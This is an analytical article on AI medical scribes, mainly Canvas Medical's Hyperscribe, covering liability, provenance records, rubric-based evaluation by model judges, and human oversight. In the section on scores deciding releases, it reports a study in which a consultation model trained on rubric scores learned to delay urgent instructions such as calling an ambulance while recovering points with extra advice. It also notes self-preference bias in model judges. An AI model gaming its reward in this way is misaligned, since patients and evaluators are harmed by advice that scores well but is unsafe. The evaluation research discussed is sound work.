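The clinician who signs a note is responsible for its accuracy, but the hospital may also be liable. NHS England warns that NHS organisations can have a "non-delegable" duty of care, meaning one they can't pass on to a supplier. If a scribe's error harms a patient and the supplier is underinsured, the trust may have to pay the claim and then try to recover the money from the supplier. NHS England advises setting out each party's liability in the contract. There is little case law on how courts would divide liability.

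Deleting the files makes that harder to settle. A trust that sues its supplier needs to show that the software introduced the error, and a clinician defending a complaint may need to show the same. With only the signed note, neither can prove that the wrong dose was in the draft. The hospital also can't show that the clinician reviewed the draft properly, because a signature doesn't show how long the review took.

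### Marking what the software wrote

A later reader can judge an entry better if they know that software drafted it. NHS England recommends adding a line to letters stating that a clinician wrote them with a scribe's help and reviewed them. If the scribe isn't connected to the record system, the clinician can add a code to the entry. However, the suggested code is "Audio Dictation", which a reader could easily mistake for ordinary dictation.

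Some Canadian guidance goes further. Atiku reports that Manitoba wants notes to name the scribe that generated them, and that Ontario wants software to flag unreviewed content and block its disclosure until someone checks it. Canvas's uncommitted commands serve a similar purpose to Ontario's flag.

A label on a whole letter doesn't show which entries came from the scribe. FHIR, the exchange format for health data, has two kinds of record that can help. A Provenance record describes how one version of an entry came about, including who or what contributed and which sources they used. An AuditEvent records an action in the system, such as someone opening, changing or exporting a file. For the metabolic panel in the lisinopril example, a simplified Provenance record might look like this:

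```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{"reference": "ServiceRequest/panel-1/_history/2"}],
  "recorded": "2026-12-01T14:40:00Z",
  "agent": [
    {"type": {"text": "author"},
     "who": {"reference": "Device/scribe-version-7"}},
    {"type": {"text": "verifier"},
     "who": {"reference": "Practitioner/dr-lee"}}
  ],
  "entity": [
    {"role": "source",
     "what": {"reference": "DocumentReference/transcript-88"}}
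  ]
}
```

The record's target is the second version of the order, with the scribe listed as author, the clinician as verifier and the transcript as source. This is clearer than a chart that lists only the clinician's name, as Canvas's does when software acts through a clinician's login. But the record applies to a whole entry, so if a clinician rewrites half of a long Plan, it won't show who wrote which sentence unless the system also keeps the earlier version.

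If the hospital deletes transcript 88, the source reference points to a file that no longer exists. The hospital could keep a hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. If the patient had obtained a copy before the deletion, someone could use the hash to confirm that the copy was unaltered. But nobody could recover the conversation from the hash if no copy survived.

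## How does an error found in use become a tested fix?

Clinicians can comment on Hyperscribe in free text during or after a visit. Canvas's team links each comment to an investigation record, looks for the cause and, if the software is at fault, changes a prompt, a schema or the interface. According to Shah and colleagues, the team then runs the changed version on 823 stored cases and compares its scores with the previous version's before releasing it. The team followed this process for the prompt that had led Hyperscribe to record the psychiatric history of a patient's father as her own.

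### What happened to 107 comments

The team collected 107 comments between September and December 2025 and sorted them into five themes. Some comments fall under more than one.

| Theme | Comments | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate commands | 42 (39.3%) | 2 improvements, 2 customisation requests, 2 customer education |
| Praise | 26 (24.3%) | None needed |
| Workflow and session control | 22 (20.6%) | 3 improvements, 2 feature requests |
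| Too much or too little detail | 18 (16.8%) | 5 customer education, 2 customisation requests |
| Speaker misattribution | 8 (7.5%) | 1 improvement |

An investigation can end in one of six ways:

- **Improvement made.** Engineers change a prompt or code, for example to separate past medication orders from current ones.
- **Customer input requested.** The complaint is ambiguous, so the team asks the clinician what they expected.
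- **Customer education.** The software worked as designed, but the clinician expected something else.
- **Feature request created.** The clinician wants something new, such as resuming a recording after pressing Stop.
- **Investigation issue created.** The problem needs longer research, as the cross-patient contamination did.
- **Customisation request.** An organisation needs its own setup, such as a template for one specialty.

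The table lists only 19 outcomes. One fix can resolve several complaints, as the single improvement for misattribution did, so more than 19 complaints may have been resolved. But none of the 19 outcomes involved a long investigation, so the table doesn't show how the team handled its hardest problems.

Customer education is the most common outcome, with seven of the 19 cases. Some of these are surely misunderstandings, but if several clinicians expect the same thing and don't get it, the design may be wrong. The developers themselves decide whether the software "worked as designed", so a clinician from outside the company could review a sample of these decisions.

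Letting users customise the prompts addresses complaints about detail, but a practice may then run a combination of prompts that nobody has tested on the stored cases.

Some fixes can't be tested on stored cases. One clinician complained that they couldn't stop a paused session without resuming it first. The team replaced the text buttons with icons for play, pause and stop, added a status indicator and made the transcript easier to find. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that scores for finished notes don't measure these changes, although about a fifth of the comments were about workflow.

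### Did the number of errors fall?

The share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% by December, while the share of positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their process works.

The monthly numbers behind these percentages must be small. The September figures match 11 error reports among 14 comments, and the December figures match 6 among 20. These counts give 95% confidence intervals of 52% to 92% for September and 15% to 52% for December, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop if each comment came from a different clinician. However, December's 30.0% could also be 12 error reports among 40 comments, one more report than in September, so the lower percentage doesn't show that the number of error reports fell.

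The share of comments that report errors can therefore fall even if the number of errors stays the same or rises. To see whether Hyperscribe improved, we would need error reports per visit, but Shah and colleagues don't give the number of visits.

The comments also came from early-adopter practices, and Shah and colleagues warn that this may over-represent enthusiastic users. Clinicians who disliked Hyperscribe may have stopped using it by December. Those who stayed may have learned to speak in a way that suits it, or grown tired of reporting the same fault.

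There was no comparison group either. Canvas could have released each new version to half the practices first and compared error reports per visit between the two halves. Without such a comparison, we can't separate the effect of the fixes from the effects of newer language models and more experienced users.

Complaints about short plans and misattribution nearly disappeared after changes aimed at them. This is better evidence than the overall percentages, but the numbers are small.

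### Who comments on a free-text scribe?

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the visit numbers missing from the Hyperscribe study. At a large US hospital system, 470 physicians used Abridge's scribe for 50,123 visits between June 2024 and October 2025. Only 55 of them left written comments. They wrote 467, on fewer than 1% of visits, and one physician wrote 151 of these.

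Software grouped the comments by similarity, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. They removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, which left 390. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), was about medication errors, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for changing a dose gradually. Another 59 (15.1%) were mostly about missing discussions, such as those about the risks and benefits of surgery, and 37 (9.5%) were about misattribution or mistaken identity.

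The 18.5% is a share of comments, not the share of notes with a medication error. It also depends on what counts as safety-related, and the 390 comments include complaints about formatting and missing phone numbers. The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. A sleep group still appeared when the researchers limited each physician to ten comments.

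The 72 medication comments amount to about one for every 700 visits. The true error rate is probably much higher, because physicians can correct an error without reporting it. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians rated individual drafts and found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of them. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but a hospital shouldn't treat a lack of comments as evidence of safety.

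The two sets of themes also serve different purposes. Dai and colleagues grouped comments mainly by what was wrong in the note, so a hospital can see that medication needs attention. Most of the Hyperscribe themes describe what the software failed to do, which helps an engineer decide where to look. A wrong dose would probably count as an inadequate command, but we can't tell how many of those 42 comments were about drugs. Recording both the clinical content and the responsible stage would let a team fix the most dangerous faults first.

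A company can turn feedback into tests without Hyperscribe's architecture. Abridge says it tests new versions on de-identified visits chosen to suit the change. For a cardiology feature, these might be visits by patients with several previous procedures. Physicians compare the old and new outputs without knowing which is which, and a few partner organisations try new features before everyone else. After release, Abridge monitors ratings, reported errors and the edits clinicians make.

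*From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues) uses data from more than 21,000 visits to turn user feedback into checklists that a model can apply to new notes. Canvas instead has a separate list of criteria for each stored case.

### Scoring a note against a rubric

The list of criteria for a case is called a rubric. Each criterion begins "Reward for" and has a weight that reflects its clinical importance. A language model reads the note and gives each criterion a score between 0 (not met) and 1 (fully met). Shah and colleagues calculate the score of note *n* on rubric *R* as

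S(*n*, *R*) = 100 × (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₖsₖ*) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₖ*)

where *w* is a criterion's weight, *s* is how well the note meets it, and *k* is the number of criteria.

Here is a made-up rubric for the lisinopril consultation. Every Canvas rubric must include criteria like the last two.

| Reward for | Weight | Correct note | Faulty note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording that lisinopril must wait for the kidney results | 4 | 1 | 0 |
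| Ordering a metabolic panel | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Covering the conversation completely | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Not repeating what the chart already contains | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct note scores 100%. The faulty note scores

100 × (4 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 50%

Suppose the Plan correctly tells the patient to wait, but a draft prescription for lisinopril from an earlier round is still in the note. This note could also score 100%, because it meets all four criteria. All the weights are positive, so an extra order loses no points. The clinician could add "Reward for not prescribing lisinopril today", but only if they thought of that error when writing the rubric.

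Rubrics are better suited to catching omissions. A specific criterion such as "ordering a metabolic panel" resembles the fact-by-fact checks that Fox and colleagues found more effective than asking a model whether anything was missing. The compulsory criterion on completeness is closer to that open question. But a list alone doesn't solve the problem. One judge in their study wrote a checklist of about 25 items for each consultation, and its paired discrimination on omissions was only 0.647, where random guessing would score 0.5.

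The median rubric has five criteria, two of them compulsory, which leaves about three for the details of the case. Three may be enough for a short exchange about one drug. In a longer case, a note could leave out an allergy and lose points only on the general criterion.

The weights are uncertain too. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the importance of the same clinical details, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 when a different pair of models used written grading rules. Canvas's clinicians chose the weights for each case themselves, so a note that missed a follow-up might lose 40 points on one rubric and 15 on another.

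### Which rubrics pass the test?

Twenty clinicians wrote the rubrics. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote criteria to capture that judgement, either from scratch or from a draft.

To check the rubric, the scoring model scored both notes three times. The rubric passed only if

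lowest score of the preferred note > highest score of the rejected note

For example, if the preferred note scores 90, 86 and 88 and the rejected one scores 52, 60 and 55, the rubric passes because the preferred note's lowest score, 86, is higher than the rejected note's highest, 60. If the rejected note scored 87 on one run, the rubric would fail.

The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed. The team used 1,646 of these, two per case from different clinicians. Nearly half of the rubrics failed, probably not at random. A rubric can fail because it is badly written, because the two notes are almost equally good, or because the scoring model can't detect the difference that matters to the clinician. If a clinician rejects a note for a subtle omission that the model misses, a rubric describing that omission is likely to fail. The rubrics that pass would then over-represent errors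 that the model can already detect.

The clinicians' comments support this concern. In a survey after the project, they said treatment plans, including medication changes, follow-up and imaging orders, were especially hard to turn into criteria. One wrote that rubrics "tended to be very generic", mostly for treatment plans. Hyperscribe turns these decisions into orders, so the test may be weakest where mistakes can do the most harm. Another clinician said some comparisons felt like finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring rules.

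On the rubrics that passed, the preferred note scored a median of 82.9 points more than the rejected one. The gap is large partly because the test removes rubrics that can't separate the notes. The clinicians had also seen both notes before writing the criteria. A stronger test would apply each rubric to new notes for the same case and ask the clinician, without showing the scores, which note is better.

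Scores were very stable when repeated, with a median difference of zero between runs. This makes versions easier to compare, but a model can also score consistently while missing the same omission every time.

### What the rubrics cost

The clinicians spent 919 hours on the work, including training. Valuing their time at $100 an hour, Shah and colleagues calculate a cost of about $29.50 per accepted rubric. They use a count of 3,108 accepted rubrics, slightly more than the 3,060 they give elsewhere. The cost rises to about $56 per rubric if only the 1,646 that the team kept for the cases are counted.

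OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also wrote one rubric for each of the 823 cases, for about $14 in total, or about 2 cents each. These rubrics didn't have to pass the test that the clinicians' rubrics did. Even if half of them were useless, they would still be more than 700 times cheaper than the clinicians' rubrics.

Once the rubrics exist, testing a new version on all 823 cases, with ten notes for each, costs about $3,600. A small company could afford this for every important change, but could not pay clinicians to read all 8,230 notes each time.

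### What does agreement of 0.42 to 0.46 mean?

To find out whether the cheap rubrics can replace the expensive ones, Shah and colleagues ranked the ten notes for each case by their scores on each rubric and compared the rankings. They used Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of notes and asks whether two rubrics put them in the same order. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

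Ten notes form 45 pairs. The reported agreement (tau) of 0.42 to 0.46 between the model's rubrics and the clinicians' means that they rank roughly 32 or 33 of those pairs in the same order. Agreeing on 32 pairs and disagreeing on 13 gives a tau of 19/45, or 0.42, while 33 agreements give 0.47. Random rankings would agree on about 22 or 23 pairs.

These figures come from the last three versions of Hyperscribe. On the same notes, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other at 0.38 to 0.43, so the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did. On the first four versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other (0.47 to 0.57) than with the model's (0.34 to 0.44).

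Most of the change came from lower agreement between the clinicians' rubrics. Averaged across the versions, it fell by about 0.12, while agreement with the model's rubrics rose by about 0.06. Shah and colleagues attribute part of the fall to "ceiling compression". In the later versions, at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%, and notes that are all close to the top of the scale are hard to rank.

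They also credit improvement in the model's rubrics, but o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the team seems to have used the same 823 throughout. If so, the rubrics didn't improve, and the newer notes may differ in ways that both the model's and the clinicians' rubrics reward.

A single model also did all the scoring, so "agreement between clinicians" here means that two clinicians' rubrics produced similar rankings when that model applied them. If the model tends to score long notes higher, they will rank higher under both rubrics, and tau will rise. Having clinicians rank some of the notes directly would avoid this.

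Agreement also depends on how a judge is compared with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Two judges with the same agreement can also differ greatly in safety. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe and two judges each agree with the clinicians on 95. One judge misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five but also flags five safe ones.

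Model-written rubrics are therefore useful for cheap, frequent checks that a change hasn't made the notes much worse. But the agreement figures don't show that these rubrics can replace clinicians in deciding what a safe note must contain.

### Can the scoring model favour some notes?

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether models grade their own outputs too leniently. It used tasks where ordinary software could check each criterion, such as "no commas". When an output failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if they had written the output themselves. On HealthBench, a set of medical chat conversations with physician-written rubrics, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Combining the verdicts of several models reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

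Half of Hyperscribe's test notes come from OpenAI's models and half from Anthropic's. A scoring model from either company could favour that company's notes. Each version has the same mix of vendors, so much of this bias should cancel out when the team compares two versions that differ only in a prompt. It might not cancel out when the team replaces the language models, because the scoring model may favour one generation more than another. A scoring model from a third company would be a sensible check.

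### When the score decides what clinicians use

Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a model judge in effect becomes part of the treatment when its scores decide which version clinicians use. Suppose a scribe leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, but the note still gets a high score because the judge's rubric has no criterion for that instruction. Developers who try many prompts and keep the one with the highest score may then choose one that drops such instructions more often.

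In one study, developers trained a medical consultation model on the sum of its rubric scores. The model learned to delay the most important instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and to recover the points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than before when judged by physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. Canvas's formula also adds up points, so several minor successes in a note can offset a serious omission. Choosing between seven versions leaves much less room to exploit this weakness than training does, but the risk grows with every prompt the team tries on the same cases.

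Abou Mrad and colleagues propose comparing the old and new versions on sealed cases that developers have never used. Assessors wouldn't know which version wrote which note or how the judge scored it, and the team would decide in advance what result would block the release. The article is an opinion piece, and the feasibility of these proposals is untested. But a small version seems practical, since clinicians could compare 100 pairs of notes in a little over eight hours at five minutes per pair.

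Canvas Medical publishes its evaluation code and benchmarks, partly because "there is a lot of gaming when it comes to AI benchmarks". This lets outsiders check its results, but the sealed cases would have to stay private.

Shah and colleagues don't give a minimum score for release or a maximum acceptable drop. A median score can also hide a serious new fault. If a change ruins the notes for eight of the 823 cases, about 1%, the median will hardly move, even if all eight patients have drug allergies. The team should therefore look at every case whose score falls sharply, and set a separate rule for criteria that involve allergies, doses and urgent follow-up.

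The choice of cases also limits the test. The 736 real cases come from only 168 patients at practices that use Canvas, and the other 87 are synthetic. Only 4.4% of all cases involve severe illness. The median transcript has 419 words, or about three minutes of speech, because the team used segments of visits rather than whole ones. In cases that short, later rounds have little chance to revise earlier ones, although such revisions are central to how Hyperscribe works.

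It would be better to add a new case for each confirmed complaint than to treat building the cases as a one-off effort, as Shah and colleagues do. For example, if a prescription stays in the note after the clinician changes their mind, the new case should put the decision and the reversal in separate chunks and require that the final note contain no prescription. The team could then check that the old version fails the case and the new one passes, and rerun the case before every later release.

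## Do these designs help oversight whatever the model's quality?

Shah and colleagues write that Hyperscribe's inspectable steps "make governance tractable regardless of underlying model quality". If that is right, a clinic could adopt the design now and keep its benefits through every later change of model. The claim is easy to confuse with one about accuracy, so it helps to separate four quantities:

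- how often the scribe makes an error;
- how often someone notices the error before signing;
- how often engineers find the source of an error that someone noticed;
- how much harm an unnoticed error can do.

A better model mainly lowers the error rate. The claim is that the design improves the other three quantities, whichever model the scribe uses.

### A calculation with a fixed error rate

Suppose a free-text scribe and a staged scribe each write 1,000 notes, and each makes one error in 10% of them. The figures in this example are invented.

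| | Free text | Staged |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 100 |
| Errors noticed before signing | 40 | 60 |
| Noticed errors whose source engineers find | 10 | 45 |
| Errors that reach the chart | 60 | 40 |
| Share of those that cause serious harm | 10% | 5% |
| Cases of serious harm | 6 | 2 |

The number of harmful errors is

notes × error rate × (1 − share noticed) × share harmful

so the staged design cuts serious harm by two-thirds although the model is no more accurate. Finding sources doesn't enter the formula, because it helps later patients: engineers who know the source of 45 errors can fix more of them in the next version than engineers who know the source of 10.

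The design could also make unnoticed errors more harmful. Hyperscribe drafts orders that are ready to send, so an unnoticed error may do more harm there than in a paragraph of text. If 15% of the staged scribe's unnoticed errors caused serious harm, it would also have six cases of serious harm, and the improvement in noticing errors would not have reduced that number.

### Results for seven versions of Hyperscribe

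Shah and colleagues ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same 823 cases and had a language model score the notes against rubrics.

| Version | Main change | Median score | Lower quartile | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 84.0% | 54.2% | 90.0% |
| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% | 90.0% |
| 3 | New schemas for parameters | 83.6% | 50.0% | 89.9% |
| 4 | Instruction detection by note section | 83.3% | 58.5% | 89.0% |
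| 5 | Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simpler stages | 94.8% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% | 100.0% |

Changes to the prompts, schemas and instruction detection left the median near 84%. Detecting instructions by section may have helped the weaker notes, since the lower quartile rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. The newer models then raised the median by 11.4 points. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models probably improved quality more than prompt or schema changes did. The table supports this conclusion, though version 5 may also have included other changes.

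The choice of vendor mattered too, even with the same architecture. Clinicians picked the best and worst notes for a case without knowing which model had written them. Of the notes they picked from Anthropic's models, 72.1% were picked as best, compared with 56.8% for OpenAI's.

Notes with a median score of 95% still need plenty of oversight, because the median doesn't show how bad the lowest-scoring ones are. The scores for version 5 have a standard deviation of 27.9 points, which is large given that three-quarters of them are above 81%. For both figures to hold, the lowest quarter must average about 50% or less. Many of the notes that a clinician most needs to catch are in that quarter.

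The experiment tested quality, the first of the four quantities, but not oversight. Nobody measured whether clinicians noticed more errors in one version than another, or whether engineers traced them faster. All seven versions also had the four stages and the command types, and none wrote a free-text note, so the experiment can't compare the staged design with an alternative. Shah and colleagues didn't test their claim that scribes producing free text "from opaque reasoning" struggle to offer the same traceability.

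The missing comparison would need at least four scribes: an older and a newer model, each in a free-text and a staged version. If the design helps whatever the model's quality, people should notice and trace more errors in the staged version with both models. The benefit could still be smaller with the newer model, which the phrase "regardless of underlying model quality" does not rule out. A clinic deciding whether to pay for the design would want to know if it is.

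### Would newer models change the results?

Hyperscribe's pipeline used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, which newer models have replaced. Canvas doesn't appear to have published a rerun with current ones. The nearest substitute is Vals AI's *MedScribe* (2026), a leaderboard of single models writing free-text notes from synthetic transcripts. On 19 November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 91.4%, and Sonnet 4.5 scored about 84%. GPT-4.1 isn't listed. The cases and rubrics differ from Canvas's, so we can't use these scores to judge whether free text is better or worse than Hyperscribe's commands.

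A newer model isn't always better. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76.1%, about eight points below Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 77.6%, compared with 88.1% for GPT-5.1. Length may explain part of this, because longer notes tend to score higher on this test. Even so, a clinic that upgraded its scribe just because a newer version was available could get worse notes, and it would need its own test cases to find out.

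Speed also limits the choice of model. Opus 5.5 took more than seven minutes per test on average, which might be acceptable for a note written after the visit. Hyperscribe, by comparison, completes a processing round in about eight seconds, although each round covers only a short chunk of the conversation. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly as well as Opus 5.5 (91.0%) in 77 seconds, which is still slow for drafting during a conversation.

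### What survives a change of model

Validators, logs and limits on actions are ordinary software. A validator that rejects "thirty" in a numeric field rejects it from any model. Hyperscribe has no command for cancelling a prescription, so no model connected to it can draft a cancellation. The logs record each model's prompts and responses in the same place under the same labels.

Canvas Medical advertises this as a way to swap in specialised models, such as ones for cardiology or oncology, without changing the command structure. In version 6, for example, the team gave the simpler stages to smaller models, which cut costs by an estimated 20% to 30% and left the median score unchanged. A scribe that does everything in one call to one model can't divide the work this way.

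There is also some evidence from other kinds of AI system that similarly accurate systems can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The figures don't show that stages or schemas caused the difference, but they do show that a hospital can't use an accuracy score to predict how much reviewing it will have to do.

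Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a mathematical reason to treat accuracy and ease of checking separately. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

A missed error costs *c* minutes of somebody's time later, and an error found now costs *R* minutes to fix. A reviewer who knows all these numbers and wants to minimise the total should keep checking until the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error falls to

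*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

This threshold doesn't depend on *q*, the model's error rate. The table uses invented values, with *c* − *R* set to 100 minutes.

| | Error rate | Minutes to find an error | Minutes spent checking | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scribe | 10% | 1 | 2.3 | 1% |
| Better model | 5% | 1 | 1.6 | 1% |
| Easier checking | 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5% |

In this model, improving the scribe's accuracy and making its errors easier to find both save the reviewer time, but only making errors easier to find reduces the share that gets through, by half. This holds unless the scribe errs in fewer than 1% of drafts, because checking then takes more effort than it is worth.

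The result supports designing for oversight, but it assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and weighs consequences that may fall on someone else. It also doesn't show whether Hyperscribe's commands and layers make errors easier to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies of people checking the work of AI agents. A redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate.

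### Layers are only as informative as the model that writes them

A language model produces the instructions and parameters. In the lisinopril example, a weak model might produce a single instruction of type Plan that reads "discussed blood pressure treatment and tests". This fits the schema and isn't false, but it omits the decision to wait and the lab order. An engineer could see from the log that instruction detection lost the information. But if most instructions were this vague, nearly every note would fail at the same stage, and the engineer would learn little from each trace beyond the need for a better model.

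A strong model creates a different problem, because it can do more of the work within one stage. It might recognise that the clinician has changed their mind, connect the kidney test to the drug, ignore a story about a relative, and write an instruction complete enough for the later stages to simply copy. Its instructions would be better, but all the reasoning behind them would happen inside one call to the model. If the model made a mistake, the log would show that it occurred during instruction detection, but not which of those judgements was wrong.

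The value of a trace therefore depends on where errors arise. If nearly all of a strong model's errors occur in instruction detection, an engineer could identify that stage without opening the log. Shah and colleagues don't report how errors were distributed across the stages, or whether the newer models changed the distribution.

The claim "regardless of underlying model quality" is too strong for the layers. Hyperscribe will store them whichever model it uses, but how much an investigator can learn from them will depend on the model. The claim is better supported for the action limits, which work whatever the model outputs.

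### Reviewers relax when errors become rare

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

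Participants seemed more likely to catch the hidden defect when the agent had just visibly failed. They caught 12 of 24 when the defect came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The size of the drop is uncertain because those 11 cases come from only six people and the programming tasks differed in difficulty. The result is still a concern for clinicians, who may sign many correct notes between two serious errors.

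The code in this experiment had passed its automatic checks, much as a wrong prescription can pass schema validation. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but a clinician who sees a neatly completed prescription form may not know how little the software has verified.

Physicians also become less vigilant when they use AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Later, when a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures may not apply in practice, because the system was simulated and had a high error rate, with wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms.

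If clinicians check less carefully when the model improves, much of the benefit can be lost. In the invented example at the start, 40 of the staged scribe's 100 errors reached the chart. If a new model makes only 50 errors and clinicians still notice 60% of them, 20 reach the chart. If they notice only 30%, 35 reach it, five fewer than with the old model.

Lijo tested a version of this with a language model that checked business briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the model that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The result shows that understating the error rate can reduce checking, but it doesn't predict how clinicians behave, because the reviewer was a model that had been given explicit costs.

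*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying very accurate output can become more expensive, because human inspectors miss a larger share of rare errors. Incentives can make this worse. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers a reviewer whose pay depends on the accuracy of the final output, which is

1 − *p*(1 − *q*)

where *p* is the AI's error rate and *q* is now the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. If the AI errs 10% of the time, a reviewer who goes from catching nothing to catching half the errors raises accuracy from 90% to 95%. If the AI errs 1% of the time, the same effort raises accuracy only from 99% to 99.5%. The bonus per percentage point would have to be ten times larger to reward that effort equally, and it grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Clinicians aren't usually paid this way, but a manager who judges their reviewing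 by the accuracy of signed notes would have the same difficulty in seeing who still checks.

The design is still useful with a strong model, because limits on the model's actions work even when clinicians are tired. But how many errors people notice depends partly on how good they think the model is, so a design that helped clinicians notice errors in 2025 may help less once they have come to trust a newer model.

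### One model from audio to note

A scribe could avoid stages by using a single model to write the note directly from the audio recording. The evidence on how this compares with a staged system changed a good deal during 2026.

*Generating Synthetic Doctor-Patient Conversations for Long-form Audio Summarization* (Labrak, Grünert and colleagues, April 2026) found that staged systems, which used one model to transcribe and another to write the note, did far better than models working directly from audio. The staged systems had hallucination rates of 21% to 23%, while the two direct-audio models had rates of 99% to 100%. The organisers of a competition for audio-to-note systems planned to report a staged system as an "upper-bound reference", according to BeTraC's *Beyond Transcription Challenge* (2026).

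By November, trained audio-to-note systems rarely added unsupported claims. *The Beyond Transcription Challenge* (Chun, Garcia Perera and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.08% of claims in the best system's notes were unsupported for synthetic conversations, and 0.30% for recorded conversations between people playing doctors and patients. A language model judged the notes. The system was weaker on completeness, scoring 4.50 out of 5 on the synthetic conversations and 4.14 on the recorded ones, so omissions remained a problem.

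These results don't show that one model is better than two, because teams could train their systems on 7,200 conversations with model notes, while the staged systems had no training for the task. *Bridging the Modality Gap in Long-Form Clinical Audio* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that matters. On a measure of how well a note's medical concepts match those in the reference note, its audio model scored 0.19 before training and 0.52 afterwards. Two untrained staged systems scored 0.29 and 0.28, but nobody trained a staged system for comparison. The audio model's training also directly rewarded high scores on this measure.

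The April result is also doubtful because the way the models were run may have made them look worse than they were. When Chun and colleagues ran the same family of untrained audio models again, 18% to 24% of claims were unsupported, compared with nearly all in April. They used a different judge, but the concept score, which needs no judge, was also much higher.

Two other comparisons had different results. *DASHA* (2026) tested the extraction of medical conditions from Indian doctor-patient conversations in mixed languages. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.6 working directly from audio, while the best transcript-based system, which used a different language model, scored 34.9. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) made a fairer comparison, between speech models and staged systems built on the same language model. One speech model behaved almost exactly like its staged counterpart, and the staged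 systems did better in background noise. The paper concludes that many speech models in effect transcribe internally and then write.

If so, an audio-to-note scribe may go through much the same steps as a staged one without leaving a transcript to inspect. A hospital could transcribe the recording separately and compare the result with the note. The comparison could show that the note was wrong, but not whether the scribe had misheard a drug's name or heard it correctly and written something else.

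A single audio model without separate stages could still fill in commands that follow a schema, and the EHR could still limit which commands it accepts. The main drawback of dropping the stages is that errors would be harder to trace.

### Free text with a separate check

The other alternative is to let the scribe write free text and check it with separate software. The checker doesn't depend on the scribe's design, so a hospital could use it with any vendor's scribe and keep it when that scribe's model changes.

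Chun and colleagues' judge, like VeriFact, checks a note claim by claim, but against the transcript instead of the chart. Each conversation takes about 23 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, that costs roughly two cents, which is cheap enough to check every note. But the checker is also a language model, and its verdicts can shift for reasons unrelated to the note. The same judge gave ratings about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale when the researchers ran it with different software, and they don't know why. Checkers that start from the note also miss omissions, which can only be found by checking whether each fact in the transcript appears in the note.

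A middle layer can also be a list of facts. To write their reference notes, Labrak and colleagues had a model extract facts from the transcript, each with a supporting quotation and its position in the conversation. The model then wrote the note from this list alone. The notes scored 4.9 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.1 and 3.2 for the staged systems that wrote straight from a transcript. The comparison isn't fair, because the reference notes came from a different language model and a perfect transcript. But the approach gives a free-text scribe a layer people can inspect. Each fact also comes with its source, unlike Hyperscribe's instructions as Shah and colleagues describe them.

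| Design | Finding the source of an error | Limiting what an error can do |
|---|---|---|
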